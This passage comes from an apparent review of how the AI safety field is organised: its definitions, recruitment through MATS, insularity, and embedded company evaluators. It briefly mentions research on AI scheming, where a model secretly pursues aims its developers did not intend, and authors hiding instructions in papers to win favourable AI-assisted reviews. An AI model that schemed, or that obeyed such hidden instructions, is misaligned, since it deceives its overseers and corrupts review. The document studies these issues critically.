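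"Alignment" also changed its meaning. According to *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, it first referred to the problem of making an AI that people could trust not to act against them. After GPT-3, many researchers used it to mean getting language models to do what users want, so progress in the newer sense can sound like progress on the original problem. Krueger belongs to the community that coined the term and has an interest in keeping its first meaning. His warning is still sound, because following instructions well doesn't show that a model would be safe with much more power.

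Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, tried to decide which meaning would be best. They compared three:

- The Safety Conception includes all research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI.
- The Catastrophic Conception covers only or mainly catastrophes caused by future systems.
- The Engineering Conception includes only work that uses the methods of safety engineering.

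They found that many researchers endorse something like the broad definition when asked but use the catastrophic one in practice. They defended the broad definition because it explains why the field's usual topics belong together, and because they expected it to reduce harm. A language model can produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of what its training data contained, so it makes little sense to give the two problems to separate fields. They concluded that companies should not have separate ethics and safety teams, and that funders should support safety work that doesn't mention catastrophe.

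People worried about extinction might object that a broad field would neglect it. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that research on catastrophe would lose only its automatic advantage, and would still get priority if it did the most to reduce harm. This reply works if people can judge fairly how much harm each project will prevent. But Harding and Kirk-Giannini also point out that research on existing systems is easier to assess. Funders who choose on merit could therefore still favor problems they can measure, which is the streetlight effect Wentworth complains about.

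The broad definition would not absorb all of AI ethics either. Harding and Kirk-Giannini exclude both questions about who may legitimately hold power and work on justice for people AI has already harmed, because neither is mainly about preventing harm. An ethics researcher could therefore accept their whole argument and still want a separate field.

Their proposal and Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's "AI safety for everyone" are both boundary work of the expanding kind. This explains why researchers care so much about a definition, though it doesn't make either argument wrong. Defining AI safety in terms of catastrophe can serve interests too. Harding and Kirk-Giannini warn that it lets companies talk about safety while resisting effective regulation, which resembles the protection of autonomy that Gieryn described.

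### Two research communities and one policy debate

AI safety and AI ethics research look more like two separate attention spaces than two schools within one. In Collins's theory, rivals gain attention by answering one another, but 75% of the ethics papers and 60% of the safety papers examined in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* never refer to the other field. A researcher in either field can publish, find a job and become well known without the other side's approval. The two fields also seem to share fewer collaborators than Collins would expect of rivals. The main exception is the argument over whose values an AI should follow, where each side needs to know the other's views.

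It would therefore be a mistake to count ethics schools among the safety agendas when testing the law of small numbers. However, the separation is incomplete, and conference papers leave out the social media arguments where many people in both communities meet.

AI safety and AI ethics compete for the same audience in policy. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* describes safety as a boundary object, a concept that different groups can share while understanding it differently. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used the word for issues ranging from civil rights and lost jobs to biological security. The vague word helped groups with different worries support one policy, but it left open which worries officials would put first.

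Officials and political opponents also have less reason than researchers to distinguish between the two communities. Krueger jokes that ethics people mistake safety people for accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible, while accelerationists mistake safety people for ethicists. Such mistakes might be expected when people can follow only a few positions and treat the rest as variations on them. Krueger says that the Trump administration and technology interests associated AI safety with "wokeness", partly because early work on language models had tried to reduce racial and gender bias, and then used the association to dismiss worries about both unemployment and extinction.

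## Interviews and fieldwork: how the research became a profession

Publication records start with a researcher's first paper. By then the researcher has usually picked a subject, found a supervisor and secured funding. To learn how newcomers take these earlier steps, several people have interviewed AI safety researchers or studied the forums, fellowships and competitions that bring newcomers into the field.

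In Collins's theory, a school of thought lasts only if it finds successors. Many newcomers now enter AI safety through fellowships with application forms, tests and supervisors, so the people who design the fellowships have some say in which agendas survive.

### Ahmed's study of how the community recruits

When Shazeda Ahmed was a graduate student at Berkeley, the people worried about superintelligent AI were a close-knit group at the edge of the events she attended. In 2022 FTX's Future Fund began giving them large sums, and she wanted to see what effect the money would have. She and four colleagues at Princeton published *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* in 2024. An epistemic culture is the habits by which a group decides what it knows. The team argued that overlapping groups interested in effective altruism, human extinction and the far future had merged into one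 community, which sustains itself by recruiting people and producing knowledge together.

The study examined four activities, listed in a talk notice from Princeton CITP, the university's centre for technology policy:

- Career advice and web forums give newcomers things to read, people to argue with and suggestions about jobs.
- Forecasting turns a general worry about AI into dates and probabilities.
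- Research papers circulate on the forums, often without peer review, and other members quickly build on them.
- Prize competitions pay people to work on questions that the sponsors have chosen.

In the Overthink podcast interview *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed said her team started by looking at whom the Future Fund supported. Most people drawn to the AI safety community had studied computer science, engineering, statistics or mathematics, with some from philosophy and physics. They tended to read the same few books, including Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Many used 80,000 Hours, a career advice site that rates problems by how important, tractable and neglected they are. According to Ahmed, AI safety first appealed to the site's readers as a neglected problem, but it has since received so much money that it is no longer neglected.

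The same advice should steer newcomers away from crowded agendas within AI safety. But a job board can list only posts that already have funding, so it probably directs them back to established agendas.

Not everyone who joined shared the founders' beliefs. Ahmed told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that some computer science professors had used Future Fund money to take a semester off teaching and saw it as just another grant. Others wore clothes with effective altruist slogans but told her they only liked the community. She found most of her interviewees earnest.

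The four activities show how the community's ideas spread, but not how many people each activity recruits. They are also normal ways to build a field. The founders of bioethics and of law and economics used fellowships and seminars too, so the use of these methods is little evidence of whether the ideas are sound. In a separate project, the Princeton team asked people working on alignment what they did each day and how they knew they were making progress. Those questions bear more directly on why people chose one agenda over another.

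The study has its own problem with insiders, because it appeared in a special issue of the journal *First Monday* whose contributors reviewed one another's papers. The editors told Hendrix that reviewers elsewhere had discouraged this kind of work for naming power or seeming negative about the community. That may be true, but the arrangement meant that sympathetic critics reviewed a paper about a closed community. *Studying People to Study AI* took another precaution by disclosing its team members' backgrounds, including that three of them also engage with technical AI safety.

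In *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, the law professor Frazier (2024) replied to Ahmed. He agreed that the community would remain influential because its members were spread across companies, universities and policy organizations, but thought that its range of countries, disciplines and financial interests made it hard to dismiss as insular. Frazier was describing a much larger group than Ahmed was. It included people who fear that AI will worsen existing social and political problems, many of whom Ahmed would place outside AI safety. Both could be right, since a broad movement can contain a smaller, insular group.

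A later Tech Policy Press essay on the meaning of AI safety drew on Ahmed's account but also cited the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that machines might come to dominate people. The community Ahmed describes therefore spread and financed a worry much older than effective altruism.

### What 17 researchers told FAR.AI

Euan McLean of the AI safety research nonprofit FAR.AI interviewed 17 people between March 2023 and February 2024 for *Big Picture AI Safety*. They included Ngo, Nanda, Krueger, the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger, and Ajeya Cotra, who worked on AI risk at Open Philanthropy. McLean looked for varied opinions and backgrounds, for seniority, and for people he could easily reach. He asked how AI might cause a catastrophe, which work would do most to prevent one, and what mistakes the field had made.

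Mechanistic interpretability was the most popular research direction, with six people in favour and two opposed. Four favoured testing models from the outside, and four favoured work on governance. Hubinger considered interpretability essential because he thought no other method could rule out deception. Cotra and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research wanted more outside testing instead. Cotra thought such tests might get the field 85% of the way, whereas interpretability could in principle get it all the way but had made little progress so far.

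These interviews took place before the disappointing tests of sparse autoencoders, so the enthusiasm for interpretability rested on what it might achieve. Nanda himself put it in the category of "big if true". There were few interviewees, and interpretability led the other directions by only two people, a lead offset by the two who opposed it.

Interviewees also named mistakes:

| Mistake | People who named it |
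|---|---|
| Relying too much on abstract argument | 9 |
| Being too insular | 8 |
| Communicating badly with the wider world | 6 |
| Helping to bring about the leading AI companies | 5 |
| Thinking too little for themselves | 4 |
| Being too close to those companies | 3 |
| Calling for a pause in AI development | 3 |
| Neglecting policy and the public | 3 |

McLean did not raise every topic with everyone, so the other eight did not necessarily approve of abstract argument. Several interviewees criticized MIRI, but he found nobody from there who was available to interview. Hubinger defended MIRI's early theoretical work, saying there had been no highly capable general-purpose models to experiment on, but he thought the best work was now all experimental.

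The complaint about independent thought is most relevant to how newcomers choose an agenda. Daniel Filan, who had interviewed many researchers for his podcast, thought people asked too often for the community-approved way to get involved. Alex Turner objected to "hero worship" of a few leaders, and Ole Jorgensen suspected that many people defer to others without noticing. If Jorgensen is right, asking newcomers why they chose an agenda will not reveal how much they deferred. These observations also all come from people who were already established.

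### Entering through MATS

The best-documented route into the field is MATS, a fellowship in Berkeley and London that pairs newcomers with established researchers. It began on a small scale in late 2021. MATS's *Summer 2022* and MATS's *Summer 2025* give the size of two cohorts, and MATS's *Summer 2026* gives the plan for a larger one. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* adds the number of completed applications:

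| Summer cohort | Completed applications | Fellows | Mentors | Share admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Not given | 31 | 7 | 33%, according to MATS staff |
| 2025 | 1,454 | 98 | 57 | 6.7% |
| 2026 | 2,210 | About 120 | 100 | 5.4% |

Admission has become much harder since 2022, but the last two rows may not be comparable. MATS staff put the 2025 admission rate at 4.3% when they counted everyone who entered the first stage. If the 2026 figure also includes people who got no further than that stage, admission became slightly easier from 2025 to 2026.

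A fellow gets a stipend, housing, computing power and about three months with a mentor. About three-quarters of fellows then continue for another six to twelve months, according to *Applying to MATS*, a recruitment post from January 2026. To continue, fellows need their mentor's endorsement, and reviewers assess their work so far without knowing who did it.

MATS is large compared with the field. *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship* announced that the program began running three cohorts a year in 2026. If each were as large as the summer one, MATS would train about 360 people a year, some of them for policy work. One estimate, based on the staff of known organizations, put the field at about 600 full-time technical people in 2025, twice as many as in 2022, and another 500 in non-technical work. This probably leaves out many people who adjust commercial models, since Arb Research's estimate for them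 alone is almost as large.

*Applying to MATS* also reports that about 80% of alumni work in AI safety or security and that around 10% have helped found an organization or research team. A more recent MATS page puts the share working in the field at 75% for those who took part before 2026. These figures are high, but MATS selects people who already want to enter the field, and some would have done so without it. Comparing fellows with applicants who narrowly missed a place would give a better idea of the program's effect.

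### Language models in selection and review

MATS used language models to help choose its summer 2026 fellows. A model first removed applicants who clearly fell below a minimum standard. Models then scored the rest against written criteria. For experimental research, research skills counted for 50% of the score, technical skills such as programming and mathematics for 35%, and soft skills for 15%. About 600 people reached the last stage, where mentors ranked them and MATS made about 120 offers.

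One part of the formula favours people who already fit an existing agenda. MATS multiplied the research score by 1 if an applicant's experience directly matched the streams they had applied to, by 0.85 if it was adjacent, and by 0.6 if it was distant. If two applicants each score 80 out of 100 on everything, the one with directly relevant experience gets a total of 80 and the one from a distant field gets 64.

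This is reasonable if the aim is to find people who can finish a project in three months. But Azoulay and colleagues found that newcomers with ideas from elsewhere wrote many of the most influential papers after a star scientist died, and the formula makes it harder for such people to get in. The formula may not have changed many outcomes, since mentors made the final choices. MATS could find out by checking whether mentors rated the distant applicants who got through lower than the others.

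Applicants to the same cohort were not allowed to use language models to write their applications, except in tests that permitted it. Language models are also a problem in academic peer review, where overworked computer science reviewers increasingly hand papers to ChatGPT, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. The machine-learning conference ICML condemned this and also banned authors from hiding instructions in their papers to get favourable reviews.

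AI may also change which skills mentors want. A MATS staff member said that most mentors now look for people who can run experiments well, but that AI was starting to do more of this work. The staff member expected knowledge of strategy and the ability to manage others to matter more. This forecast comes from someone who sees many applications, but no published hiring figures confirm it.

### Mentors and their pupils

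The way MATS organizes its teaching could produce Collins's chains of teachers and pupils. One or more mentors lead each stream, which has its own research agenda, and MATS compares choosing a stream to applying to doctoral supervisors. In 2026, Abram Demski sought fellows with mathematical and philosophical skill for agent foundations, while ARC wanted mathematicians for its theoretical approach to explaining neural networks. Nanda had already worked with about 60 MATS fellows and was offering the pragmatic kind of interpretability that his team had adopted only months before. A leader's change of mind can therefore reach new recruits within months.

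Some fellows have gone on to lead groups themselves. Marius Hobbhahn, a former fellow and later a mentor, runs Apollo Research and says in *Apply to MATS Summer 2026* that Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS". Timaeus and Simplex, two small research organizations, also came out of MATS. Frickel and Gross would expect a movement to gain from a programme where its members spend months with possible recruits.

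But Collins also expects the most ambitious pupils to break with their teachers, and the largest MATS stream seems better suited to producing colleagues than rivals. Dozens of researchers from Anthropic, Redwood, OpenAI and elsewhere pitch projects to its fellows. The researcher who pitches a project usually supervises it, and fellows often go on to work for one of the same organizations. Meeting a mentor for an hour a week may be enough to learn a method, but it leaves little time to take on the mentor's disputes with other researchers.

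Fellowships could also raise Collins's upper limit of six schools, if a shortage of recruits sets that limit. With 100 mentors for 120 fellows, MATS can give many small agendas at least one fellow, so its funding may sustain agendas that would otherwise have attracted no one. Those agendas will last only if the fellows later get jobs that let them continue the work.

MATS also selects its mentors. For summer 2025, 115 people applied to be mentors, and the programme ended up with 57. When a selection committee turns down an agenda's leader, the agenda loses a chance to recruit before any newcomer has heard the arguments for it. The philosophers Collins studied had to impress pupils and rivals, but no single committee controlled their access to most of the talent.

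The need to show results may push fellows toward some agendas more than others. One mentor who walked around a MATS poster session thought most of the projects were shallow, but acknowledged that deep work is hard to complete in three months. Even when mentors want fellows to spend the time thinking, a finished project helps the fellows' careers more. One applicant with no technical background had struggled to find a mentor who would let people just think about intelligence. These accounts support Wentworth's story of Alice and Bob, in which people with quick results stay and the others leave, but they are only a few people's impressions.

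Lists of projects could provide better evidence. In *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (December 2026), Garg collected the projects offered by MATS and three other programmes and labelled them by theme. He regards each project as a bet by senior researchers on what the next generation should learn. Such a list shows what mentors offer, so finding out what newcomers want would also require the number of applications to each stream. Testing Collins's claim about teachers and pupils would require following fellows for several years to see who kept their mentor's agenda, who founded a rival one, and who trained pupils of their own.

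### Fast work among friends

The interviewees who called AI safety insular had different outsiders in mind. Two thought the field had dismissed AI ethics researchers too quickly, two wanted more contact with universities, and two thought it undervalued other disciplines. Another two complained of jargon that made the community seem like a cult. Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, suspected that some members kept outsiders away on purpose.

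Transformer, a publication about AI, reports that many researchers live near one another in London or the San Francisco Bay Area, and that some share homes or are couples. It also reports that much of the money comes from a small circle of donors. Coefficient Giving, the best known of them, is also Transformer's main funder. According to Transformer, anyone who wants to join the Alignment Forum, even someone with a job in alignment, must first win "significant trust" from existing members, for example by posting good work on LessWrong.

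Defenders of close networks say they save time. Alex Altair told Transformer that when choosing people for his agent foundations group, he found it much easier to consider someone he already knew than to vet a stranger. Hobbhahn said that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which he likened to three years in other fields. People who expect AI to transform the world within two years may not want to spend months writing for reviewers.

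This is a good argument for sharing work before peer review, as most machine-learning researchers do, but a weaker one for showing it mainly to friends, because a preprint is just as fast and anybody can criticize it. Researchers have more reason to rely on people they trust when they need to discuss confidential models or dangerous findings, though even then they could invite a few outsiders to check the work. In a 2023 forum post quoted by Transformer, Krueger collected weaker reasons for not publishing in academic venues, including that people did not know how to write such papers and already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to.

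*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, about two-thirds of them academics. Most were unfamiliar with scalable oversight and with instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all have reason to seek power. This suggests that many academics who could review alignment papers would need to learn some basic terms first. The safety researchers in the survey were slightly less familiar with concepts from ordinary machine learning, but this result is weak because only about ten of them took part.

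In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) proposes a professional code that would require outside checks. He argues that alignment researchers need stricter standards than other AI researchers because they have to show that a rare disaster will not happen. In his pilot study of ten alignment papers, nine discussed their limitations, but none cited an independent replication, outside audit or external attempt to break its main claim.

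The result sounds worse than it is, because a paper can hardly cite a replication that others carry out after it appears. Later researchers did test some of the field's best-known claims, including those about sparse autoencoders. Navaie also coded the papers alone and did not compare them with papers from other parts of AI. A larger study with a second coder is under way, but it would also have to examine later papers to measure how often other teams verify alignment research.

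### Scheming models and signing apes

A pointed warning about insularity came from people who work on AI risk themselves. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at Britain's AI Security Institute, compared research on scheming, in which an AI secretly pursues aims its developers did not intend, with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. Psychologists taught chimpanzees to make signs and reported that some combined them into meaningful phrases. Herbert Terrace had hoped to show the same with a chimpanzee called Nim, but he later studied recordings and concluded that Nim was mostly responding to his teachers' prompts.

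Summerfield and colleagues see three of the old faults in research on scheming: researchers attribute human traits to their subjects too readily, rely on striking anecdotes, and lack a clear theory of what they are looking for. They also offer a social explanation, in a passage that Transformer quotes. Most of the papers, they say, come from a small, overlapping group who already believed that very powerful AI might arrive soon and so may be inclined to see "rogue" behaviour in ambiguous results.

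The comparison is useful because a group with shared expectations can mislead itself without anyone being dishonest. But AI researchers can correct such mistakes more easily than the psychologists could. They can run the same model thousands of times, change one sentence in its instructions, and give the experiment to a sceptic. Nobody could make a copy of Nim and raise him with different teachers. Another team can find out in days whether a result about scheming disappears when someone rewords the prompt.

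Bias can also work in the other direction. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that the company had "a much, much lower bar" for publishing claims about AI's benefits than about its harms. Another former employee described policy, communications and legal staff searching papers for anything unflattering, which made some people avoid projects that might produce it. An employer may prefer not to hear about scheming, just as a researcher's friends may be too ready to believe in it. Evaluators who are really independent could help with both problems.

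### Evaluators with desks at the companies

Evaluation began as a sideline of another agenda. METR was a project of ARC until it became a separate organization in 2023, and ARC kept its theoretical research. The split was friendly. Two groups with different skills stopped sharing an organization, and neither had to reject the other's premises in the way Collins would expect rival schools to.

METR grew out of the network it now has to judge. Its founder and several of its researchers had worked at leading AI companies, and it hired other staff from effective altruist organizations that give grants or career advice. These people know how the companies operate and can start work quickly, but they may find it awkward to publish harsh findings about former colleagues.

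In autumn 2026 two companies agreed to let outside assessors work inside them. Anthropic (October 2026), in *An update on independent evaluators*, compared METR's staff to the examiners who work inside banks. OpenAI (November 2026) described its own arrangement in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The terms differ:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Assessors | Six METR staff | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
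| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each group |
| Publication | Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports | The groups publish independently |
| Company's powers | Can require narrow redactions | Can redact confidential information and request delays |

Anthropic gives its other evaluators less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI admitted a wider range of groups, including the startup Goodfire.

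The comparison with bank examiners is too generous in one respect, because bank examiners work for a regulator that can demand access, whereas METR is at Anthropic by Anthropic's agreement. Still, being inside a company lets assessors check things that no outside test could show, such as how staff use an unreleased model. That would also partly answer the charge of insularity, because the findings would no longer depend on what the company's own researchers chose to publish.

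These agreements make evaluation a more recognizable job for people choosing a career, with a place to work and reports to write. Evaluation can attract people who enjoy testing systems, whatever they believe about superintelligence, and it can survive without a famous leader. But the job depends on access that the companies control, so evaluators will have a strong reason to stay on good terms with them unless governments make access compulsory or several companies compete to be seen as open.
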